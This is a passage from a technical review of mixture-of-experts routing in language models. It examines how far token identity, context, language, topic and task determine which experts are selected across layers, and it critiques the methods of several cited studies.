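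I = √(Σₜ [p(t) · a(t)]²) · ‖w‖

where p(t) is the weight the router gives the expert for token t (zero if the expert isn't selected), a(t) is the neuron's activation and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron writes to the output.

Two samples from the same group shared many more of these neurons than samples from different groups. To see whether vocabulary explained this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only token types that occurred in both samples of all nine groups.

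| Model | Gap, all tokens (percentage points) | Gap, shared token types | Share of gap remaining | Number of shared types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8 | 42.9 | 86% | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.7 | 42.2 | 90% | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47.2 | 42.7 | 91% | 11 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51.0 | 42.1 | 83% | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.5 | 37.4 | 88% | 10 |
| OLMoE | 50.7 | 37.4 | 74% | 8 |

The gap is the overlap within a group minus the overlap between groups. Most of it remained when only shared token types were counted, so different vocabularies explain only a small part of it. The token did affect routing, since this restriction raised the overlap between groups in every model, from 24% to 48% in OLMoE.

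Only 6 to 11 types passed the filter, and they made up 9% to 16% of the text. Since the groups include both Chinese and code, these types are probably mostly punctuation, digits and line breaks, so we can't assume that nouns and verbs behave the same way. The filter also controls which types are included but not how often each occurs. If code has more line breaks and chat has more commas, code and chat could favour different neurons even if every comma went to the same experts.

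A larger problem for our question is that the measure combines routing with what happens inside the experts. Two commas can go to the same expert but activate different neurons there. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much the groups would overlap if the neurons in each expert always kept the same order of importance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, using all tokens, the estimate was about 29%, but the actual overlap was 16%. So the domains differ partly in which neurons they use within the same experts. Counting how often each shared token goes to each expert in each domain would isolate routing.

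### How many of the experts change

Hayashi and colleagues collected programs that allow a more direct estimate. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote 851 complete C programs in response to one request for a sorting function. The researchers treated programs as equivalent if they compiled to identical machine-level instructions, then aligned the texts and compared the selected experts. The last column below converts the average Jaccard similarity into an approximate number of shared experts, using s = 2kJ/(1 + J).

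| Positions compared | Average Jaccard similarity | Experts in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same token, equivalent programs | 0.649 | 6.3 |
| Same token, different programs | 0.483 | 5.2 |
| Different tokens, equivalent programs | 0.179 | 2.4 |
| Different tokens, different programs | 0.175 | 2.4 |

The expert overlap between different tokens from these texts is a better baseline than random choice because it includes the effects of uneven expert use and the common prompt. Occurrences of the same token share about three to four more experts than this baseline. Context still changes about three of the eight chosen experts when the programs differ, even though they all perform the same task in the same language.

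The overlap falls further as texts diverge. In 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a branching point, the similarity for matching tokens was 0.578 just after the branch and 0.294 after 200 more tokens, or roughly 5.9 and 3.6 experts in common. Position can't explain the decline, because the comparison was always between tokens at the same position. But 200 tokens after the branch, only 2% of positions had matching tokens, which with 20 pairs is less than one match per position on average. The mix of matching tokens may also have changed, which could account for some of the fall, since similarity for the same token ranged from 0.52 for numbers to 0.69 for keywords (from only 23 cases).

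The lookup tables that Lasy and colleagues computed give a rough upper limit on how many experts two occurrences of a token in unrelated texts have in common. Suppose a token goes to expert e on a share pₑ of its occurrences. Two random occurrences then have Σₑ pₑ² experts in common on average, while the average number of experts that the best possible table predicts correctly is the sum of the k largest shares. The first number can't exceed the second, because it is a weighted sum of the shares in which no weight is above 1 and the weights add up to k. Such a sum is largest when all the weight falls on the k largest shares.

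The gap can be large. In the earlier example of a token with four favourite experts, the table predicted 1.9 of four experts correctly on average, but two occurrences of that token would share only about 1.1.

The actual table for gpt-oss-20b predicted about 1.9 of the four experts at layer 4 and 1.2 at layer 12. The most that the token alone could predict is somewhat higher, because the table had little data on rare tokens. But two occurrences of the same token in unrelated passages probably share fewer than half their experts at layer 12, and quite possibly at layer 4 too. In OLMoE, the table predicted about 4.5 of the eight experts at layer 11, so the token could account for slightly more than half of them.

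## How the signal changes from early to late layers

The unigram table for gpt-oss-20b predicts the choice of experts best at layer 4 and worst at layer 12, then improves slightly at layers 16 and 20. We'd expect a decline, because each layer adds other information to the token's embedding. The partial recovery is harder to explain, but it suggests that later routers respond to something that again correlates with the token.

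### Which earlier components drive the scores

Because the router is linear, each score is a sum of contributions from everything that earlier parts of the model have added to the residual stream. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to trace a layer's routing back to its sources:

zᵢ = wᵢ · (x₀ + Σₛ aₛ + Σₛ mₛ) / r

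Here x₀ is the token's embedding, aₛ is the output of attention layer s, mₛ is the output of expert layer s, and r is the typical size of the entries in the whole sum. The sums run over all attention and expert layers before the router, and wᵢ includes the learned gains. Dividing every term by the same r keeps the contributions additive.

The variance of a component's contributions across the experts measures its influence. A component that adds 0.5 to every expert's score has zero variance and can't change their order. One that adds 1 for half the experts and subtracts 1 for the rest has a variance of 1.

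Li and colleagues applied this method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using web texts cut to 32 tokens. They left out each text's first token, which has a different pattern of scores. In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influences the first two routers, but its influence then falls rapidly. The first attention layer has its largest effect on the router immediately after it. Beyond the first four layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually influence a router more than attention outputs do, although 32-token texts give attention little context.

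The method credits each contribution to the last component that wrote it. If an early expert doubled the part of the vector that identifies the token, the method would credit the expert, even though later routers would still be responding to the token. So the embedding's direct influence can keep falling while the token becomes a better predictor of routing, as happens between layers 12 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

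A few experts affect routing far beyond the next layer. In OLMoE (counting layers and experts from 0), the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 peaks around layer 6 and again near layer 10, while the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grows until the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 has the most influence on all later layers. Several of these are "super experts", whose outputs are extremely large. This makes their high variance less surprising, since doubling the length of a component quadruples its variance.

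Li and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each layer-1 expert in turn and measured how far the top eight experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9's contribution had by far the largest effect. Expert 9 also controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and the two have a large effect on later layers only in combination.

This is causal evidence about the scores, but it doesn't measure how many selections changed. A swap between the first- and second-ranked experts counts as a change, even though the same eight experts still run. A large effect also doesn't mean that expert 9 helps the router distinguish between tokens. If its output added the same pattern of scores to every token that reached it, it would act like a bias for those tokens, and its variance would be just as high.

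### Do surface features disappear in the middle layers?

Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that language, token identity and position "do not drive expert selection" in the middle of the network. They trained probes to recover each property from the router-visible and router-blind components, and scored the probes by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the component contains nothing about the property and 100% if it fully determines it. In all six models, most of the information about the three properties was in the blind component. The gap between the two components was widest in the middle layers and narrowed at the earliest and final ones, where Ye and colleagues believe these properties re-enter the routing signal.

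The blind component has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible one in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 89 times as many in gpt-oss-20b (2,848 against 32), so some gap would appear regardless of what the router read.

Suppose two languages differ along one direction of gpt-oss-20b's hidden vector by five standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. A classifier that uses the whole vector is right more than 99% of the time. A random set of 32 directions captures, on average, 32/2,880 of the squared difference. That leaves a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, so a classifier that uses only those directions is right just 60% of the time. Language would look nearly absent from these directions, even though they were chosen without regard to language.

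The number of experts is the same in every layer of a model, so the small probe's size alone can't explain the change with depth. But a general weakening of the signal lowers a small probe's accuracy more than a full probe's. If the difference in this example were ten standard deviations in an early layer and five in a middle one, the full probe would stay above 99% while the small one fell from 70% to 60%. The gap would widen even if the router's directions were no worse than any others. Ye and colleagues don't report results for a control subspace of the same size. Probes on 32 random directions, or on the 32 leading principal components, would show whether the router's directions contain less information about language than others do.

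The token probe is also limited to the 100 most common token IDs. These are probably mostly punctuation and function words, so the result may not hold for the rest of the vocabulary.

Lookup scores rule out the strongest version of the claim, because a token can help predict the choice of experts only if the visible component contains some information about it. The unigram table does better than chance even at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, and it predicts more than half of the selected experts at layer 11 of OLMoE's 16 layers. The visible component therefore contains information about the token at these depths, though the dip in gpt-oss-20b is in the same direction as Ye and colleagues' trend.

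A second test by Lasy and colleagues shows almost no trend. They listed the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert in gpt-oss-20b, and used the list to guess whether the expert had processed any of the highlighted tokens in a short passage. The F1 scores at five layers ranged only from 0.28 to 0.32, with the lowest again at layer 12. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so the list predicted poorly at all five layers and the test had little chance of detecting a change between them.

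### Routing across languages

Translations offer a different way to study the middle layers, because they change nearly every token while keeping the meaning. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran parallel passages in English and 12 other languages through four models. For each passage, they averaged the router's softmax weights over all tokens, then compared the result with that for the English version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

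JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of average weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the two sets are the same and largest if they have no experts in common. Routing entropy also changes with depth, so the researchers corrected the divergence for it.

The divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and low in between. This U-shape was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In gpt-oss-20b, the divergence was higher in the first layers than in the last. Phi-3.5-MoE fit the pattern only when its first two layers were excluded, because its first layer used the same few experts for every language. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed the U-shape for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

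In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B by counting selected experts instead of averaging weights. They called an expert language-exclusive if it was among the 15 most used for a language and that language accounted for more than 40% of its use across ten languages. They found many such experts in the early layers, few in the middle and more again near the end.

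Middle layers seem to respond less to language and more to subject or task. Translations are routed similarly there, and Bandarkar and colleagues found some evidence that this isn't because middle layers route all text alike. In their comparison of English medical and mathematical texts with general English text, routing diverged most in the middle layers, though the pattern was weaker than for languages.

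Language still affects routing in the middle layers to some extent. Related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, had more similar routing there than unrelated ones. Bambara, which the models barely understand, stayed far from English in all layers. In general, the better a model answered questions about passages in a language, the closer its middle-layer routing for that language was to English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. This fits the idea that shared routing depends on the model extracting the meaning, although languages with more training data could have both higher accuracy and routing closer to English for other reasons.

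Chen and colleagues then disabled the language-exclusive experts in five layers at a time and tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages. The table averages the results for each language when its own experts were disabled.

| Layers affected | Correct answers | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| 0–4 | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| 22–26 | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| 43–47 | 78.4% | 56.9% |

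Disabling experts in the early layers made the model misread questions, and its accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Disabling experts in the late layers mainly made it mix languages. Its language consistency in French, which measures whether it answers in the intended language, fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. Disabling experts in the middle layers had a small effect, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because those layers had few exclusive experts to disable. Disabling the same number of experts in each region would be a fairer comparison.

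The late layers may separate languages because they are preparing the next token, which has to be in the right language. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the experts chosen for random pairs of tokens within a text. In the last layers of Phi-3.5-MoE, the pairs shared far more experts in other languages than in English. They think the model has only a small set of experts for producing non-English text. In ordinary text the current token and the next one are usually in the same language, so these results can't show whether the router responds to the current token's language or the next one's. A useful test would be to examine how the router handles the last token before a switch of language.

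### Specialisation and confidence

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that routing specialisation in OLMoE rose early in the network and again, more strongly, in the middle layers. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of related tokens, using the vectors with which the model predicts its output. They measured specialisation as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of clusters each expert received and the average mix for its layer. The rise in the middle layers is the opposite of what one might expect if routing there depended less on the token.

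Ye and colleagues also studied OLMoE, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The measures may be measuring different properties. An expert that receives most chemical terms would score high on routing specialisation even if the visible component couldn't distinguish "acid" from "base". A router that shifted from separating individual tokens to separating groups of related ones could therefore produce both results. Specialisation by subject would also raise Herbst and colleagues' score, because texts on different subjects use different words.

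Herbst and colleagues also examined which tokens each expert's output made more likely. By this measure, specialisation increased sharply in the late layers, most of all for the finest clusters. However, this measures the experts' output after the router has selected them, so late experts could promote very specific words even if the router chose them based on broad information.

Studies disagree about how confident routers are in late layers. A router is confident if it gives a few experts much more weight than the rest. Researchers usually measure this by the entropy of the router's softmax weights, which is low when the router is confident and highest when all experts have equal weight.

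| Study | Model | What was measured | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Four models | Entropy of the weights for each token | Falls, most steeply for languages other than English |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Entropy of expert use over all tokens of a language | Fairly stable, then falls near the end |
| Sharma and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gap between the two largest weights, and entropy | Most confident near layer 20, least confident late |

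In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) recorded routing for 878 programming prompts in a model with 40 layers and 256 experts per layer. Routing was diffuse in the early layers. The gap between the two largest weights peaked at about 0.024 near layer 20 and shrank to about 0.006 by layer 37. Entropy in the late layers was 5.30 to 5.35, close to the maximum of ln 256 ≈ 5.55. Spreading the weight evenly over 200 experts would give an entropy of 5.30.

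This conflicts with Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that routers grow more confident towards the end. The two studies used different models and texts, and they may also have calculated entropy differently. Suppose a router gives all of one token's weight to expert 1 and all of another's to expert 2. Each token's entropy is zero, but the entropy of their average weights is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Sharma and colleagues describe their weights as per-token but also refer to a layer's "most-routed expert", so it isn't clear whether they averaged before or after computing the entropy. If they averaged before, a high value would mean that the router used the experts evenly across tokens, which is compatible with confident choices for each token.

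Even an undistorted measurement of a router's confidence wouldn't show what information the router uses. In a router without biases, doubling all the logits lowers the entropy without changing which experts are selected. Confidence can also be equally high whether the routing depends on the token's identity or on the subject of the text.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that experts in late layers are interchangeable because routing there is diffuse. They disabled the 40% of experts with the smallest weights in one region at a time, then counted how many of 100 outputs stayed close to the original. The count was 64 for layers 0–9, 67 for layers 10–29 and 80 for layers 30–39. But the middle region has twice as many layers as either of the others. If the damage added up evenly across layers, disabling experts in ten middle layers would substantially change about 17 outputs, slightly fewer than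 the 20 in the late region. A change near the end also has fewer later layers to disrupt, so the late region could appear tolerant even if its routing were sharp.

### Unrelated prompts in the last layers

Wang and colleagues found that prompts on unrelated subjects can use almost the same experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. Their main example compares a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, with a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. While the model processed the two texts, each expert in the deeper layers was active about as often for one as for the other. These rates diverged once the model started to answer the exam question, and they diverged sooner in later layers.

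A layer that used one set of experts for punctuation and another for words would also give similar profiles for unrelated texts, so matching profiles don't prove that every token went to the same experts.

To see how widespread the overlap was, Wang and colleagues wrote one paragraph, found the 12 experts out of 32 that it used most in each of the last layers, and disabled the other 20. They then measured the negative log-likelihood of other texts, which is higher the worse the model predicts them. With experts disabled in the last two layers, the negative log-likelihood rose by less than 10% on prompts from four different subjects. One paragraph was therefore enough to identify most of the experts that mattered for all four.

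The disabled experts matter mainly for text that the model generates or reads as its own answer. When the researchers included answers as well as prompts, the negative log-likelihood rose substantially, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written the answers itself. The small increase on prompts alone therefore doesn't mean that experts in these layers are interchangeable.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that gpt-oss begins its answers in much the same way whatever the question, with a fixed marker for its reasoning and then a phrase such as "We need to". If the last layers are already preparing this opening, their hidden vectors will be similar for all prompts, and a linear router must give similar vectors similar scores. The chat template, which wraps a prompt in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, also seems to contribute, because without it the overlap between unrelated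 texts was smaller, though it still increased with depth.

ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, which follows instructions but doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable collapse. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways. The explanation is also more convincing for the end of a prompt, where the answer is about to begin, than for a token in the middle of a long passage. Comparing overlap at each position would test it, because overlap should be strongest near the end of the prompt if preparation for the answer is the cause.

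The other models in the comparison didn't collapse on ordinary prompts either, but Wang and colleagues moved them towards collapse by repeating the input up to 12 times. Repetition strengthened the direction that the hidden vectors share, and texts from different domains were then routed nearly as similarly as texts from the same domain. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the chat template, so extra copies of its markers can't be the cause.

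Repetition also lets the model predict the next token, from the second copy onwards, by looking up what followed the current one last time. With 12 copies, this applies to about 92% of the tokens. Late layers that route according to the upcoming output might treat all of these tokens alike because the model is copying, regardless of subject. Repeating the same words in a new random order each time would prevent this copying and show whether the similarity remains.

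## Topic, task and meaning recoverable from routing over whole texts

The experts chosen for all of a text's tokens can together be strong evidence of its topic, even when the choice for any one token is weak evidence and no expert specialises in a subject. Two studies of the same model can therefore both be right when one finds that its experts don't specialise by topic and the other recovers a text's topic from its routing.

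### How small differences add up

Suppose a layer selects a certain expert for 13% of tokens in mathematical texts and 12% in legal ones. The selection of that expert for a single token is weak evidence of which kind of text the token came from. If the two kinds are equally common, it raises the probability that the text is mathematical from 50% to 13/25, or 52%.

Over 1,000 tokens, the share that goes to the expert varies by chance with a standard error of

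√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.125 × 0.875/1,000) ≈ 0.0105

This is about one percentage point, the same size as the difference between the two kinds of text. If we guess "mathematics" whenever the share is above 12.5%, we will be right about 68% of the time. When m experts each differ by the same amount δ, the distance between the two kinds of text, in standard errors, is

d = δ · √(nm) / √(p(1 − p))

The best guess is then right with a probability equal to the share of a standard normal distribution below d/2. For 1,000 tokens, this gives 68% with one expert, 97% with 16 and well over 99.9% with 100. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so slight differences in a small fraction of them would be enough to make the guess right almost every time.

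The formula assumes that choices are independent across tokens and experts, and that all texts of one kind have the same underlying rates. Real routing violates each of these assumptions to some extent. Neighbouring tokens often share experts. If choices came in identical runs of ten, 1,000 tokens would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and accuracy with 16 experts would fall from 97% to 73%. Experts in neighbouring layers may also respond to the same property, so they add less information than independent experts would.

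Variation between texts of the same kind is harder to overcome, because longer texts don't average it out. If an expert's underlying rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points among both mathematical and legal texts, using that expert alone would never distinguish the two kinds with more than 60% accuracy, however long the text.

A router could produce nearly all of this difference by responding only to the current token, without responding to the subject. Suppose it always selects the expert for an equals sign and selects it for 12% of other tokens. If equals signs make up 1% of the tokens in mathematical texts and never appear in legal texts, the expert's selection rates are 12.9% and 12%. To test whether vocabulary explains the difference, one could predict each text's routing profile from a unigram table and its token counts, subtract the prediction from the real profile,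 and see whether the remainder still identifies the subject.

### Topic in Mixtral, gpt-oss and OLMoE

Jiang and colleagues looked for topics in Mixtral by comparing how its experts' tokens were distributed over subsets of the Pile, and found little systematic variation. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets, including scientific papers, legal texts, code and web pages. For each expert i and subset u they calculated a preference:

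preference = P(u | i) / P(u)

An expert's preference for a subset of tokens is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the subset, divided by the subset's share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, it also equals P(i | u) / P(i), the fraction of the subset's tokens that go to the expert divided by the fraction of all tokens that do. A value of 1 means no preference. If an expert processes 12.5% of all tokens, a preference of 4 for code means that it processes half of all code tokens. Its highest possible preference is 8, which would mean it processes all of them.

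At layers 4, 12 and 20, most preferences were close to 1, although a few experts strongly favoured a subset such as GitHub or ArXiv. If each subset had its own dedicated experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence against the idea that each expert has a single coherent domain, at least if those domains match the Pile's subsets. They also take it as support for their own view that each expert handles a set of unrelated features.

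Despite this result, the subset could still be easy to recover from the routing. The expert in the example above would have preferences of 1.04 for mathematics and 0.96 for law, which would look like no preference on a plot. Yet 16 such experts would identify a 1,000-token text 97% of the time, under the assumptions above. The Mixtral result leaves the same possibility open. Vocabulary could explain the few strong preferences, since GitHub and ArXiv are full of programming symbols and formatting commands that are rare elsewhere.

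In OLMoE, whole routing profiles differ clearly between tasks. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, gave the instruction-tuned version 80 prompts, 20 each for coding, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and had it generate 32 tokens per prompt. A logistic regression identified the category from a prompt's routing profile 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The categories were easiest to tell apart around layer 13 of 16.

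The average cosine similarity between profiles was 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different ones. Random routing could produce a similarity close to the first figure. If a layer chose 8 of 64 experts at random for each of n tokens, the expected similarity between two profiles would be about n/(n + 7), which is 0.82 for 32 tokens. The low similarity between categories is more informative, because random, balanced choices would not produce it.

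Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed text from routing, which shows that routing reveals much about the tokens. Avinash's classifier may therefore be detecting words, although Avinash considers its accuracy striking because it receives only the routing. Coding prompts probably share words such as "function", and story prompts may nearly all ask for a story. A classifier that only counted words might do as well, but Avinash did not include one for comparison. The sample is also small, with 16 prompts in each test fold, so the reported spread of 6.1 percentage points between folds is about one prompt.

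Better evidence that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation comes from OLMoE. When Zhou and colleagues counted only token types that occurred in every group of text, about three quarters of the difference between groups remained. However, their measure combined routing with activity inside the experts.

Routing can also reveal a text's subject when each layer has few experts. SciDFM, an 18.2-billion-parameter science model, selects two of eight experts per layer, as Mixtral does, but its developers trained it from scratch. In *SciDFM*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared the model's routing for 100 research papers each in mathematics, chemistry, biology and physics, and for 100 molecules and 100 protein sequences. They summed the router's scores over each text, applied a softmax in every layer, and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The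 papers clustered by discipline, and the molecules and proteins lay far from all of them.

Their method exaggerates small differences because it sums the scores before applying the softmax. If one expert leads another by an average of 0.01 per token, its total lead over 1,000 tokens is 10, and the softmax gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. The plot therefore doesn't show how much individual routing choices depend on the discipline. Vocabulary could also explain the clusters, since papers in different disciplines use different words. Sun and colleagues think vocabulary is probably why molecules and proteins are far from everything else in the plot, since SciDFM has special tokens for atoms and amino acids.

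### Experts used in every domain

Some experts seem to be active whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and recorded the router's weights in three models. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then kept those that best combined high rank with stable rank. They call this group a standing committee.

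The top-k experts for any two domains had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, this means that about seven and a half of the eight experts were the same. The committees had one to five members and received a large share of the router's weight.

| Model and layer | Committee members | Share of the weight | Share if the same k experts always split the weight equally | Share if all experts were equally used |
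|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 64 | 70.5% | 66.7% | 6.3% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% | 62.5% | 3.9% |

The committees' shares are far above what they would be if all experts were used equally, but only slightly above those in the fourth column. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token. If the layer always selected the same six and weighted them equally, any four of them would hold two thirds of the weight. So the large shares add little to the finding that the selection hardly changed between domains.

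This may be because Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with a fixed cue such as "Answer:". If theirs did, the last token was the same in every domain, and a router that responded only to that token would have selected the same committee of experts in every domain.

They repeated the analysis on web texts in ten languages, where the last token varies. DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had committees of one to four experts, which held between 12% and 66% of the weight, so a fixed ending can't be the only cause. But in the 14 layers that allow a comparison, only 8 of the 32 members of the committees for exam questions were also on the same layer's committee for web text. The committees are stable across exam subjects but much less so across kinds of text.

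Vocabulary could explain part of the remaining overlap. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "the", "in" and "which" went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. Every domain contains "the", so a router that chose experts by token would use some experts constantly and others depending on the subject.

Topics can be recoverable from routing even when domains share a committee. The procedure includes a domain only if its routing vectors form a sufficiently distinct cluster, so the domains that shared a committee still differed in their routing.

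Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers that the paper highlights cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The committee's experts clearly matter for the answer. But Wang, Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show why the router selects these ones.

### How training may cause the differences

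These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The work on Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b looked at the preferences of individual experts, while Avinash and Sun and colleagues compared whole profiles, which can differ clearly even if every preference is weak. Training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Possible factors are Mixtral's probable origin in upcycling and load balancing over small batches.

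Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, examined the effect of balancing with data for which they could define ideal routing. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, including German, Korean, Thai and Arabic. Most of these models had a single mixture-of-experts layer, which selected 4 of 32 experts, so each language could have four experts to itself. They measured specialisation by routing purity:

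purity = (1/E) · Σᵢ maxₐ (fᵢₐ / fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens routed to expert i, and fᵢₐ is the part of that share from language a. An expert that receives only one language contributes 1 to the average, and one that receives all eight equally contributes 1/8.

The models had to balance the experts' load over 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 text sequences. With one sequence, they specialised almost entirely by using their experts less evenly, but with more sequences they could specialise and still use the experts evenly. The number of sequences mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods. Limiting the number of tokens per expert also reduced specialisation, because the models then had to balance the load within small groups to avoid dropping tokens.

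Falke and colleagues trained models whose routers had to send the half of the tokens most typical of a language to that language's experts but could route the rest freely. These models predicted text better than any with a fully learned router, so learned routers don't necessarily find the most useful division by domain. Forcing every token to go to its language's experts gave the worst results.

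Vocabulary could explain the specialisation in these experiments. Most of the languages have their own script, and the purity score covers only tokens that a classifier could confidently assign to a language. A router that ignored context could therefore reach a high score. The experiments are good evidence that balancing affects whether experts divide the data by domain, but not that it affects how much routers respond to context.

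The same group trained larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens of ordinary training data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 improved the models' predictions, most of all for specialised texts such as mathematics. More specialised experts would explain this, but the group measured only prediction and how evenly the models used their experts.

These findings might help explain the weak preferences in gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI has not published the model's batch size. OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens, but that figure alone isn't enough to test the explanation either, because the effect depends on how many of those tokens the software balances together.

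A router can in principle send each task to its own expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer model and a simple artificial language. A task in this language consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. One task might combine the template "_ is in _" with pairs such as Paris and France, and another might combine "_ is spoken widely in _" with pairs such as Hindi and India.

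In this construction, one attention head writes a vector that depends on the template and the position reached in it, and a second head writes the subject, such as "Paris", into different coordinates. The router gives zero weight to the subject's coordinates. The vectors for different templates and positions are linearly independent, so a linear map can assign each of them to the right expert. The selected expert then looks up the answer.

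The proof shows what is possible under two demanding conditions. First, the hidden vector needs two dimensions for every position in every template, so 250 templates of ten words would take 5,000 dimensions, more than any of the four main models in this report has. Second, the words so far must identify the task. "Paris is" and "Hindi is" differ only in the subject, which doesn't affect the routing, so the router couldn't separate these two tasks until the next word.

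Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences built from a database of facts. Ordinary training left the routing diffuse, with or without a load-balancing loss. Tasks and experts matched clearly only when an added loss trained the router to use a specified expert for each task. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so dividing the work by task offered little benefit. The template's words define the task in this artificial language, so even perfect task routing would amount to recognising vocabulary, though from the whole sentence and not just the current token.

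### Routing weights as text embeddings

Routing can also indicate how similar two texts are in meaning. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, took the router's softmax weights at the last token of a text, joined the weights from all layers into one vector, and used it as an embedding of the text. They compared it with a more common embedding, the last token's hidden vector in the final layer, and with a combination of the two:

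similarity = similarity of hidden vectors + α × similarity of routing weights

The number α sets the weight given to the routing. They tested three models on six types of task, with and without a prompt asking for the text's meaning in one word. The table gives OLMoE's scores; higher is better.

| Task | Hidden vector, no prompt | Routing weights, no prompt | Combined, no prompt | Hidden vector, prompt | Routing weights, prompt | Combined, prompt |
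|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 44.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| Clustering | 23.8 | 17.7 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 19.9 | 36.5 |
| Classifying pairs | 47.6 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Reranking | 45.6 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 58.3 | 43.9 | 60.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 35.4 | 44.7 | 49.5 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| Summaries | 20.9 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Average | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

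Without the prompt, the routing weights were slightly better than the hidden vector on average, and combining the two helped considerably. With the prompt, the hidden vector improved much more than the routing weights did, and combining the two raised its average by only 1.4 points. The gain was larger in the other two models, at 3.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 11.0 in DeepSeekMoE.

Li and Zhou conclude that routing weights contain information that the hidden state lacks. This can be true only of the final layer's hidden vector, because each router computes its weights from its own layer's hidden vector and can't add information about the text. Combining routing weights with the hidden state may help mainly because the weights bring in information from earlier layers.

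An experiment with DeepSeekMoE on five sets of sentence pairs partly addresses this. The final hidden vector scored 60.4, the average of the hidden vectors from all layers 55.0, the routing weights 61.2 and the best combination 71.8. But averaging mixes the layers, whereas the routing embedding keeps them separate. A fairer comparison would combine the final hidden vector with separate vectors from earlier layers.

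The two embeddings also differ less than Li and Zhou suggest. The embeddings' similarity scores for the same sentence pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.51, which the paper calls low, but hidden-vector embeddings made with different prompts correlated at only 0.52 with each other.

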